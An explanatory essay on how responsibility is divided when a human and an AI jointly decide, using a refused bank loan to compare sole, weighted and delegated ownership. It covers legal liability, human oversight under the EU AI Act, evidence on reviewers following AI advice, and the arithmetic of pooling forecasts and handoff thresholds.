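# Who answers for a decision made by a human and an AI: sole, weighted and delegated ownership

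## What it means to own a decision, and the three arrangements

Somebody owns a decision when it is theirs to make and to answer for. The owner is easy to identify when one person decides alone, but harder when a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both judge the same case, as happens in lending, medical diagnosis, hiring and welfare claims. Part of the difficulty is that a modern AI system does more than carry out instructions, yet cannot be sued. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, identifies two relevant features of AI: autonomy, the ability to complete objectives with little or no human input, and adaptiveness, the ability to learn and change its outputs over time.

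Suppose someone applies to a bank for a €15,000 loan. A loan officer interviews the applicant, reads three months of bank statements and estimates a 90 percent chance of full repayment. An AI model trained on the bank's past loans estimates 40 percent. The bank lends only when the chance is at least 80 percent, and it refuses the loan. The applicant writes back to ask why. Who has to explain the refusal depends on how the bank used the two forecasts.

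### One refusal, three arrangements

In sole ownership, one party makes the decision and the other at most advises. Suppose the officer has the final word. The officer sees the model's 40 percent, rechecks the file, begins to doubt the applicant's income and refuses the application. This arrangement is familiar in research. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 54 experiments and found that the AI advised others in 32 of them and managed others in two. In 18, the human accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and made the final decision. Many of the experiments were games or simulations, so the counts show what researchers study but are a poor guide to what banks do. The model can also be the sole owner, as when a bank has its officers write recommendations and lets the model decide each case.

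Under weighted ownership, a rule combines the human's and the AI's judgments into a decision, and neither party has the final say. The rule gives each party a confidence weight, which is how much its judgment counts. If the bank weights the officer's forecast of 0.90 and the AI's forecast of 0.40 equally, the result is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65, which is below the required 0.80, so the bank refuses the loan. The officer's forecast would have needed a weight of at least 0.8 for the loan to be approved. A bank can set the weights by each party's stated confidence, its record, or both.

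Under delegated ownership, a human or organisation authorises an AI to decide and act for it within stated limits, called the delegation scope. The scope covers the tasks, resources, amounts, conditions and period of the authority. For example, the bank might let the model decide any application up to €25,000 from an existing customer, and send the letter, for one year. The model then refuses the application based on its own 40 percent figure, and nobody reads the officer's notes in the file. This overlaps somewhat with the arrangement in which a model has sole say, since an AI's authority always comes from somebody, but delegation adds the power to act on the bank's behalf.

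The limits matter more once an AI can spend money. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), mentions AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks) that buy goods for a company while staff review the purchases weekly. The company might want a contractual right to reverse any purchase within that week.

Engineers distinguish shared control, in which human and computer decide jointly, from supervisory control, in which the human sets high-level goals, monitors the system and steps in only if necessary (Douer and Meyer, 2018, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*). Weighted ownership is a form of shared control, and delegation usually comes with supervisory control.

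In a variant called confidence-based handoff, the model decides the cases it is confident about and passes on the rest. Confidence is the probability a party gives to its own judgment being right, and the handoff threshold is the level of AI confidence below which a case passes to a human. Here the model is 60 percent confident that the applicant will not repay in full. Someone at the bank set the threshold before the application arrived, and that choice can determine whether the applicant gets the loan. If the threshold is 85 percent, the file goes to the officer, who lends if the 90 percent forecast stands, but if it is 55 percent, the model refuses the loan alone.

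### What "responsible" can mean

When the applicant asks who is responsible for the refusal, the question has several meanings. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished the senses of "responsible", and much of the writing on AI starts from his list. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) keeps four of them (role, causal, moral and legal liability) and sets separate conditions for each.

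The duties of a role exist before anything goes wrong. The officer must check the applicant's income, and the bank must obey lending law. In Porter and colleagues' scheme, a model can have tasks but no duties, since only a moral agent or a legal person can bear a duty. Under their tests, a reasonable role is clear, suits its context, is achievable with the support available and does not clash with the person's other duties. A role that requires an officer to scrutinise every forecast and also close sixty files a day fails at least the last test.

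Causal contribution is a matter of fact. Porter and colleagues suggest that something is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. With equal weights in the formula, the model's 40 percent forecast caps the combined figure at 70 percent, even if the officer is certain of repayment. So the model's forecast, the weights and the 80 percent cutoff were together enough for a refusal, whatever the officer thought. By this test, the officer's forecast did not cause the refusal. The managers who set the weights did help to cause it, though they never saw the application. How much each cause contributed, its causal share, is a separate question of measurement.

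To be morally to blame for an outcome, a person must have caused it, had a real choice, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. An officer with the final word who copied the model's answer without opening the file could meet all of these conditions, but under the formula the same officer does not count as having caused the outcome.

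A party is answerable for a decision when others can properly ask it to explain and justify that decision. Accountability is answerability to a particular person or body who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. Writers often merge the two. As described in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI puts both under moral responsibility, in a single question. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" differently, to mean deserving resentment or blame. The difference between answerability and accountability matters in practice to the applicant, who can demand an explanation from the officer but can do little about a poor one, whereas a regulator or a court can act against the bank. The Edinburgh Declaration helps here because it treats responsibility as a relation, so one has to say to whom it is owed.

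In English public law, as the Law Commission summarises it, reasons should show why the authority decided as it did and what factors it took into account, and should let the affected person judge whether the decision is open to challenge. That duty applies to some decisions of public authorities and not to those of a private bank, but it describes fairly well the explanation the applicant wants.

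Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm. In negligence, a common basis for liability, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of the duty. A wrong decision about an applicant is not enough by itself to establish negligence.

These can all fall on different parties. Suppose the model's forecast was low because a data supplier had attached a stranger's default to the applicant's record. The supplier's error caused the refusal. The officer had a duty to check the record, and is the person the applicant will ask. The bank has to account to its regulator, and if a court awards damages, the bank may well have to pay for what its officer did. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a party can bear responsibility vicariously, for someone else's conduct, without having contributed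 to the outcome. Blame might lie mostly with a manager who cut the time for checks to four minutes a file, and whom nobody will think to question.

Douer and Meyer explain why a human's duty and influence diverge as systems take over more of the work. The human may lack the authority to do what the role requires, or the system may be too opaque to control even with that authority. The human may also have full power to override the system but make little difference to outcomes because of how the system and its environment behave. The law may still hold the human fully responsible.

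An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but there were also well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues recount that the driver alone carried criminal liability and that prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving division.

### Why the AI cannot be liable

When the weights are equal, "half the model's" may be an adequate description of the refusal under the formula, but the model cannot bear half the legal responsibility, because an AI has no legal personality. The Law Commission describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, commonly including the ability to own property, make contracts, owe obligations, and sue and be sued. Legal systems create it and can extend it. Companies have it, and so, in some form, do temples in India and a river in New Zealand, but Porter and colleagues note that no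 legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. An AI therefore owes no duty of care and has no money of its own to pay damages.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues legal statements on new technology, confirmed this for English private law in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, its reasoning starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable. *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), a report from SCL, an association of technology lawyers, explains that nobody can therefore be vicariously liable for an AI system's actions as such. Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, pay for a wrong that another committed, and an AI cannot commit a legal wrong. A loan officer can commit one by using the model carelessly, and the bank may then be liable.

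Several American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), a Regulatory Review essay that considers such laws premature and too categorical, lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act that excludes artificial intelligence from the state code's definition of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* summarises an Ohio proposal that would bar AI systems from bearing liability, make users liable for the harm the systems cause and extend liability to developers in some circumstances. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports a plan to stop defendants from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

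Lawmakers could change this by granting AI some legal personality. The Law Commission lists arguments on both sides, including that this might fill gaps in liability and that developers could use it to shield themselves. According to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split its business among many of them, each with very little capital. A bank could place its lending model in one such entity, and the applicant who won in court would find nothing to collect.

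Ruling out the AI does not guarantee that someone else will be liable. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that passes every relevant test but then injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. If the companies behind it took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty, and no one is liable. The Commission adds that plenty of harm that does not involve AI also leaves nobody liable, and that the question is whether a given gap in liability is acceptable. So responsibility for any part of the refusal attributed to the model must fall on a person or an organisation, or on nobody.

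### The people and organisations who remain

Four parties could own a decision. The user, here the loan officer, works with the AI on the case. The reviewer checks or reconsiders results, before or after they take effect; at the bank this might be a credit manager who hears appeals. The deployer, here the bank, is the organisation that puts an AI system to use for its own purposes. The developer is the organisation that builds the AI model or system. IMDA divides the supply side further, into those who provide models, tools, platforms and finished systems, and notes that one organisation can fill several of these roles. Under delegation, a loan may have no user, because no employee handles the file.

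Those closest to the harm often had the least say in how the system works. The Law Commission gives the example of a hospital that uses an AI diagnostic tool. The hospital deals with the patient and can stop using the tool, but may have had little control over its design. The company that prepared the training data may have influenced the results a great deal, though it never meets the patient. It is unclear who, besides the hospital, owes the patient a duty of care.

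The Taskforce's statement offers a partial answer. According to SCL's account, careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and developers of narrow, task-specific applications may often owe duties of care. Developers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability when the harm comes from a downstream use that they could not foresee or that others tested badly. A firm that sells a loan-scoring model would then be easier to hold liable than the developer of the general model on which the product is built.

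### Four questions for any arrangement

Under the formula, the model's judgment prevailed, since the officer favoured the loan. Under delegation, only the model's judgment could prevail. Where the officer had the final word, the refusal was formally the officer's, but it is less clear whose judgment prevailed, because the officer had been ready to lend until the 40 percent appeared on the screen.

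In every version, the bank chose the arrangement, and that choice could affect the outcome. The same two forecasts lead to a refusal under equal weights and to a loan under a handoff threshold of 85 percent, provided the officer keeps to the original view. It can be right to require the bank to defend its choice of arrangement even when none of its staff judged the applicant.

An officer with the final word could have changed the result. Under the formula, the officer could not have changed it, even by claiming certainty, but the managers could have by changing a weight. Under delegation, only a reviewer with the power to reverse the refusal, or a manager who had set a narrower scope beforehand, could have changed it.

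An officer who made the decision can explain the doubt about income. The bank can show the formula's arithmetic, but the 40 percent in it also needs explaining. The Law Commission warns that even the designers of a modern AI system may be unable to say why it produced a particular output, and that commercial secrecy may stop outsiders from trying to find out. Some models can produce an explanation in plain language, but IMDA cautions that it may not accurately represent the steps behind the result. The bank may therefore owe the applicant an explanation that none of its staff can give.

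## Decisions owned by one party, with the other advising

When the loan officer has the final word, the model first processes the application and the credit file and produces its 40 percent figure. The officer sees that figure when opening the case, perhaps next to a recommendation to refuse. The officer reads the file, accepts or overrides the recommendation, and signs, and the letter goes out under the officer's name. The signature shows who had the final word, but it is weak evidence of who did the judging, since an officer who spent twenty minutes on the bank statements and one who clicked through in ten seconds sign in the same place.

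### When the signature makes the officer answerable

It is fair to hold the officer answerable for the refusal if the officer had the authority to decide otherwise, had information about the applicant that did not come from the model, had enough time to use it, knew where the model tends to go wrong, and faced no penalty for disagreeing. These conditions follow fairly directly from Porter and colleagues' tests for blame. An officer needs authority, time and freedom from penalty to have a real choice, and can hardly foresee a mistake without independent information and some knowledge of the model's weaknesses.

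Authority is the easiest to check, because the bank's software usually enforces it. Suppose the software lets the officer refuse an applicant the model recommends, but requires a manager's approval to lend to one the model rejects. The officer then fully owns a refusal that goes against the model. For a refusal that follows the model, the officer is answerable only for failing to ask the manager.

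The officer interviewed the applicant and has three months of bank statements, so the condition about independent information seems to hold. It would fail if the bank replaced the statements with the model's summary of them. Douer and Meyer doubt that a human has a meaningful role when every input comes from automated functions that the human cannot evaluate. The officer and the model may also share a source, such as the credit record that wrongly includes a stranger's default, and the officer may have to phone the applicant to discover the mistake.

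If the bank gives the officer 200 files in an eight-hour day, the officer has 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks. For comparison, staff attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles review requests for default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who has not responded. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate that the attorneys spend four minutes on each debt case, in which they must verify over a dozen legal requirements. The files average about 55 pages, and the team's own trained assistants needed 14.1 minutes to review one. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether.

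The average can mislead, because the officer could spend one minute on each of 170 easy files and have about ten minutes for each of the other 30. But this works only if the officer can tell which 30 need the attention, which requires knowing where the model makes mistakes.

Loan officers can't easily learn from experience where a model's forecasts are weak. A bank finds out when a borrower defaults, but it rarely finds out that an applicant it refused would have repaid. Someone has to test the model and tell the officers about its weaknesses, for example on people with irregular incomes. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) quotes a radiologist who wanted each scan to come with a similar warning that the image quality, or a mismatch with the training data, might limit the software's performance.

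The penalty for disagreeing with the model can be hard to see, because no manager needs to forbid overrides. If the officer lends against the model's advice and the borrower defaults, the file shows that the officer overrode the model. If the officer follows the model and refuses someone who would have repaid, probably nobody will notice, so an officer with a performance review coming up has good reason to agree with the model.

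### Duty without power, and the moral crumple zone

Engineers use the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for a role in which someone is responsible for an outcome but lacks the authority to control it. A shortage of time or information has much the same effect. The bank's manual may require the officer to verify income on every application, while the workload makes that impossible. If a refusal turns out to be wrong, the bank can use the manual and the officer's signature to hold the officer responsible.

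The researcher M.C. Elish called the result a "moral crumple zone", in a paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The safety driver in the Uber case is a plausible example, though an imperfect one because the driver had also been negligent. According to Douer and Meyer, designers often leave a human in the system to deal with surprises, even though the human may have no means of handling them. Blame can also extend beyond the operator. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) relays a warning that both clinicians and patients may become scapegoats for failures that began in an opaque medical AI.

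Some limits on a reviewer's power exist for good reasons. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on people who oversee safety-critical systems, describes a dilemma in which restricting what overseers can do may make the system safer but also weakens the link between their actions and the outcome, and with it their moral responsibility. The bank might find that its officers use overrides poorly and block all approvals below a 50 percent forecast. Its lending might improve, but the officers would no longer be deciding those refusals, so the bank should stop asking them to sign.

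One reply is that the officer chose to sign, and that anyone who accepts a reviewing role also accepts a duty to object when they cannot perform it. This reply has some merit, because an officer who signs 200 files a day without objecting, knowing that nobody could check that many properly, helps the bank pretend that a human checked them.

The reply holds when the officer can recognise the problem, can raise it with someone who has the power to fix it, and can do so without risking their job. An officer can easily recognise the workload problem by dividing 480 minutes by 200, but can't recognise a flaw in the model that the developer never disclosed. Even where the duty exists, an officer who breaches it is answerable for staying silent, which is a different failing from misjudging a particular applicant. If the officer objects in writing and the manager says to carry on, the manager answers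 for the workload, but the officer still answers for missing an error that was plain on the first page.

### Workers under three configurations of authority

Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 American workers (six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management) about the AI systems they used. They compared who made the consequential decision in each workplace with who had to justify it, and found three roles for the AI, which they call assistant, arbiter and manager.

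The physicians had a software assistant that flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses, but they made the decisions and answered for them. Overriding the software was a normal part of the job. Experts preferred brief signals they could compare with their own reading, while trainees needed fuller explanations.

The bank staff worked under an arbiter, an automated underwriting system that approved or denied each loan, and they told customers the result. One banker said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other denied, and could not explain why. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical problems or natural disasters, where the system gave them few ways to add this context or change the result. The system had sole ownership of the decision, in the sense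 used here, but customers demanded explanations from staff who had neither made the decision nor seen the reasons for it. Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position an "explainer-of-record". The staff wanted reasons they could pass on, including what the customer could change to get a different answer.

In the manager role, the AI's output became the default. A scheduling system assigned some workers their shifts and stations. A recruiting director formally made the hiring decisions but described the AI's recommendation as the starting point: "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." The director is formally the owner, but because disagreeing with the AI required an explanation and agreeing did not, the condition about penalties is at best half met.

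Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each role is. Each role also came from a single sector (medicine, banking or management), so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the role and how much to the sector. The study does show that some loan officers already have to explain refusals they did not make, which is the worst combination for them.

### How often reviewers correct wrong advice

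An officer who meets all five conditions might still accept a bad forecast. Approving advice without checking it is called rubber-stamping. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) links it to fluent, confident outputs and to complacency in jobs that consist mostly of clicking buttons. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 differ widely on how often people catch the AI's mistakes, partly because the researchers count different things.

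Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right in 75 percent of cases. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict overrode 43.8 percent of its wrong advice, while those who also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, overrode 35.4 percent. Participants were more willing to follow the advice when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that agreement did not predict accuracy. About two thirds of all overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Final accuracy was between 62 and 67 percent, lower than the 75 percent participants would have achieved by always following the advice.

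People look much more resistant to AI advice in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzes ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting rearrest. When a person's first judgment was right and the AI's advice was wrong, the person kept the right answer 80 percent of the time. This contradicts Mishra and colleagues less than it seems to, because the 80 percent covers only people who already had the right answer, while Mishra and colleagues counted everyone who received wrong advice. People also resisted correct advice, switching only 34 percent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right.

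An officer who writes down an estimate of 90 percent before seeing the model's forecast is probably harder to mislead, but also harder to correct. Berger and colleagues propose keeping the human and model judgments separate and bringing in a second human when the two differ. This beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it needed the second human in 22 to 49 percent of cases. It also means the first officer no longer has the final say.

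The court study was more encouraging. Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes a case, and half of them worked with an AI assistant that cited the passages behind each recommendation. The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster than the unaided students. These conditions are close to ideal for a reviewer, and real court staff have less than half the time. The form of the advice probably matters too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, found that showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict was the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

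Specialists can also be misled by wrong AI advice, though they have caught many errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5 percent of the model's responses, and cardiologists overseeing the model usually caught them. The 27 radiologists in an older experiment did worse. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. The AI was simulated, and the experimenters had first built up trust in it with ten correct suggestions, so radiologists may well do better in everyday practice.

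Reviewers seem to do worst on the hard cases, the ones a bank would most want an officer to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 wrong, and people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more often than not.

The evidence closest to the loan case concerns discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whichever AI gave it. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025). *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) found a stronger influence among 528 people screening résumés. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's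 Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates without AI, but followed a biased recommendation up to 90 percent of the time. Severe bias shifted some people's choices by nearly 50 percentage points even though they rated the AI as poor. That weakens the argument from a duty to object, because an officer cannot report an influence they do not notice.

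A bank therefore cannot prove real oversight by counting overrides. The car-price participants overrode the AI in 30.5 percent of cases and made the results worse. Douer and Meyer have an entropy-based measure of how much a human contributes to outcomes, but the bank could start more simply by checking how often the loans that officers approved against the model's advice were repaid.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers and their employers

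The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse the output or stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties fall on the organisations, and neither article makes a loan officer personally liable for poor oversight.

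Of the five conditions, the Act covers authority and knowledge of the model's errors reasonably well. Time could count as "support", but the Act sets no minimum time per file. Neither article expressly requires information from outside the system or protects an officer who disagrees with the system. The requirement to remain aware of over-reliance seems optimistic, given how far biased advice swayed people who already thought poorly of the AI.

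These duties do not yet bind the bank. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The articles were due to apply to credit assessment from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

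A high-risk system that enters service before the relevant date is subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that installs its lending model in 2026 and keeps the same design might never have to meet Article 26 for that model. It is less clear whether retraining the model on each year's loans would count as a significant change.

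One relevant duty already applies. Article 4 used to require developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Since July 2026 they must only take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. According to the amending law, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. For now, the bank has to do something to teach its officers about the model, but the Act does not oblige it to give them the authority to overrule the model.

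### When the model decides alone

The roles can also be reversed. The officer writes a recommendation, the model takes it into account or ignores it, and the model's output is the decision. The officer can be asked whether the recommendation was careful and honest, but doesn't have to justify the decision. Since nobody can hold the model accountable, whoever chose to let it decide answers for the decision instead.

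The head of lending who automated the decision has a different explanation to give. They never saw this applicant and cannot be expected to say what was wrong with the bank statements. But they should be able to say how the bank tested the model on similar applicants, why it set the cutoff at 80 percent, how many mistaken refusals it expected, and how an applicant can get a human review. If nobody asked these questions before the model went live, the person who approved it is at fault, even if this particular refusal was sound.

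Choosing to automate can be defensible. In the car-price experiment, giving people the final word lowered accuracy by at least eight percentage points compared with the AI alone. In the court study, however, students working with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven legal requirements. A bank would need to know which of these cases its lending resembles. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, but it does not require a person to make each decision, so it does not settle whether to automate.

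Sometimes it is hard to find anyone who made the choice. In the workplaces that Lee and colleagues studied, organisations often brought in AI for productivity or coordination, and the workers' new role emerged only afterwards. A bank can likewise automate a decision without planning to, by raising the officer's quota from 40 files a day to 200 while still having the officer sign each form. The manager who raised the quota has then automated the decision, and should answer for it as if the bank had removed the officer.

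## Decisions settled by the confidence of each party

A bank can also settle a disputed application by calculation, without giving either the officer or the model final authority. It can combine their forecasts into one figure, or let the model decide when its confidence is high enough and send every other case to the officer. The outcome then depends on each party's confidence and on the weights or threshold that someone chose in advance.

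Rounder numbers than those of the first loan make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the officer puts the chance of repayment at 0.7, the model puts it at 0.2, and the bank lends when the combined figure is above 0.5. (A real bank would want much better odds.)

### Two ways to pool the forecasts

The linear pool is a weighted average. If w is the officer's weight and the model has the rest, the combined forecast is

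w × 0.7 + (1 − w) × 0.2

With equal weights this comes to 0.45, so the bank refuses the loan. The officer's judgment prevails only if it gets more than 60 percent of the weight.

The log-odds pool averages the logarithms of the odds rather than the probabilities themselves. The odds of repayment are the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default, so the officer's 0.7 becomes odds of 2.33 and the model's 0.2 becomes odds of 0.25. The bank takes the natural logarithm of each (0.85 and −1.39), averages the two and converts the result back into a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that this is the most natural way to understand what statisticians call logarithmic pooling. With equal weights the average is −0.27, or a 0.43 chance of repayment, and the bank again refuses. The officer now needs about 62 percent of the weight for the bank to approve the loan.

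The gap between 60 and 62 percent is small, but an officer with 61 percent of the weight would get the loan approved under only one of the formulas. The formulas differ much more when one party is nearly certain. If the model's forecast were 0.02, the officer would need 71 percent of the weight in the linear pool and 82 percent in the log-odds pool. Even if the forecast were zero, 72 percent would be enough in the linear pool. In the log-odds pool, the required weight approaches 100 percent as the forecast approaches zero, so a party that states near-certainty almost has a veto.

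*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right formula depends on where the forecasts come from. Averaging is correct when the forecasts describe different situations and only one of them applies, for example when a question about Cambridge might mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the forecasts rest on independent evidence about the same applicant, the bank should multiply the odds and then divide once by the odds for applicants in general, because both forecasts already include that base rate.

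The way the two forecasts are combined would have mattered to the first applicant. The officer's forecast of repayment was 0.90, the model's was 0.40, and the cutoff was 0.80. The linear pool gives 0.65 and the log-odds pool 0.71, so the bank would refuse the loan under either. Multiplying the odds gives 6, or a chance of 0.86, and the bank would lend. But that assumes that only half of all applicants repay. If 90 percent do, the bank must divide the combined odds by the base-rate odds of 9, which lowers the chance to 0.40. This equals the model's forecast, because the officer's forecast matches the base rate and so adds no evidence about this applicant.

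Tammet and colleagues prove that, with equal weights and a cutoff of 0.5, averaging the forecasts, averaging the log-odds and multiplying the odds always produce the same decision. All three approve the loan exactly when the two forecasts add up to more than 1. A bank that only counts right and wrong decisions at that cutoff therefore cannot tell the formulas apart, and may not notice that it has chosen the wrong one. With a cutoff of 0.8, the formulas can disagree about real applicants.

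### Votes, and where weights come from

The bank could also reduce each forecast to a yes or a no and weight the votes. If the officer has 51 percent of the weight and the model 49, the officer's vote decides every disagreement. Moving two percentage points to the model would make its vote decide them all instead. This is sole ownership despite the nearly equal weights, because the lighter party never changes an outcome. Measures of voting power such as the Shapley value capture this. But in the linear pool, an officer with 51 percent of the weight is overruled on the example loan, where the pooled forecast is 0.455, because the model's forecast is further from the cutoff than the officer's.

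A vote between a human and an AI works better with a second human to break ties. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on six datasets. The method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among three humans and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. In the paper's comparison with ordinary AI advice, the second human backed the AI in 71 percent of the disagreements where it was correct, but rejected it in only 47 percent of those where it was incorrect. At that rate, if a model wrongly refused an applicant and the officer objected, a second officer would side with the first slightly less than half the time.

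Designers can set the weights by their own judgment. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pooled an AI's probability with the stated confidence of clinicians who were checking whether the nerve fibres that join the two halves of the fetal brain were missing. The AI had 70 percent of the weight alongside a junior clinician and 50 percent alongside a senior one. Senior clinicians were right in 96.8 percent of cases alone and 98.1 percent when pooled with the AI, though the external dataset contained only three abnormal cases. With a cutoff of 0.5, a junior clinician who was certain of an abnormality would still be overruled whenever the AI's probability was below about 0.29. Nobody could fairly ask that clinician to explain the missed diagnosis, because no level of confidence they stated could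 have prevented it.

Past accuracy seems a better basis for weights than seniority, but the record of it can be thin. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined over 40,000 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models. Each model's weight was based on its accuracy on a sample of cases. The physicians all shared one weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases, so an excellent physician counted for no more than a poor one. A loan officer with few files on record would face the same problem. Groups that mixed physicians and models were still the most accurate, although the models are now old.

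### Handing over below a threshold

In a handoff, the model's confidence determines who judges the case. Researchers call the more general version "learning to defer", which *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces through Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). When all mistakes are equally bad, the ideal rule given in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is that the case goes to the human if the human is more likely than the model to be right on such a case.

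A simple threshold uses only the model's confidence and leaves out how often officers are right. A repayment forecast of 0.2 means the model is 80 percent confident the applicant will default. With a threshold of 85 percent, the file goes to the officer, even if officers are right about such applicants only 70 percent of the time.

One way to set the threshold is to compare costs. In the standard model that Tammet and colleagues use, a case should be reviewed when the chance of a mistake exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of the mistake. If a review costs €40 and a mistake €400, the bank should review every case with more than a 10 percent chance of a mistake, so the threshold is 90 percent. This assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. If the reviewer gets 20 percent of files wrong, a review is worthwhile only when the model's chance of a mistake is above 30 percent,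 and the threshold falls to 70 percent.

The €400 also counts only the bank's loss. A bank that turns away a good applicant loses some interest, while the applicant may lose a house or a business. A threshold based only on the bank's costs will therefore send too few refusals to an officer. The bank could use separate thresholds for approvals and refusals, and *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) studies how to choose them.

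In an invented example, a bank with 1,000 applications raises the threshold. Its reviewer gets 20 percent of files wrong, whatever the model's confidence.

| Model's confidence | Applications | Mistakes if the model decides | Mistakes if the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent or more | 600 | 30 | 120 |
| 75 to 90 percent | 250 | 45 | 50 |
| Below 75 percent | 150 | 55 | 30 |

With a threshold of 75 percent, the model decides 850 applications and makes 75 mistakes, and the reviewer decides 150 and makes 30. An executive who is worried about the AI then raises the threshold to 90 percent. The model's mistakes fall to 30 and the reviewer's rise to 80. The total has risen from 105 to 110, but the automated path looks much safer, and the reviewer's share of the mistakes has jumped from 29 to 73 percent. The reviewer is as good as before, but anyone who judged them by their number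 of mistakes would blame them for the executive's decision.

The real effect could be worse, because a reviewer's skill may not stay constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers who improve as they warm up and then get worse as they tire. If the jump from 150 files to 400 raised the reviewer's error rate from 20 to 25 percent, the reviewer would make 100 mistakes instead of 80. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) adds that deferral can leave reviewers with cases that mostly have the same correct answer, which may change how accurately they judge.

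### Attributing a mistake after a handoff

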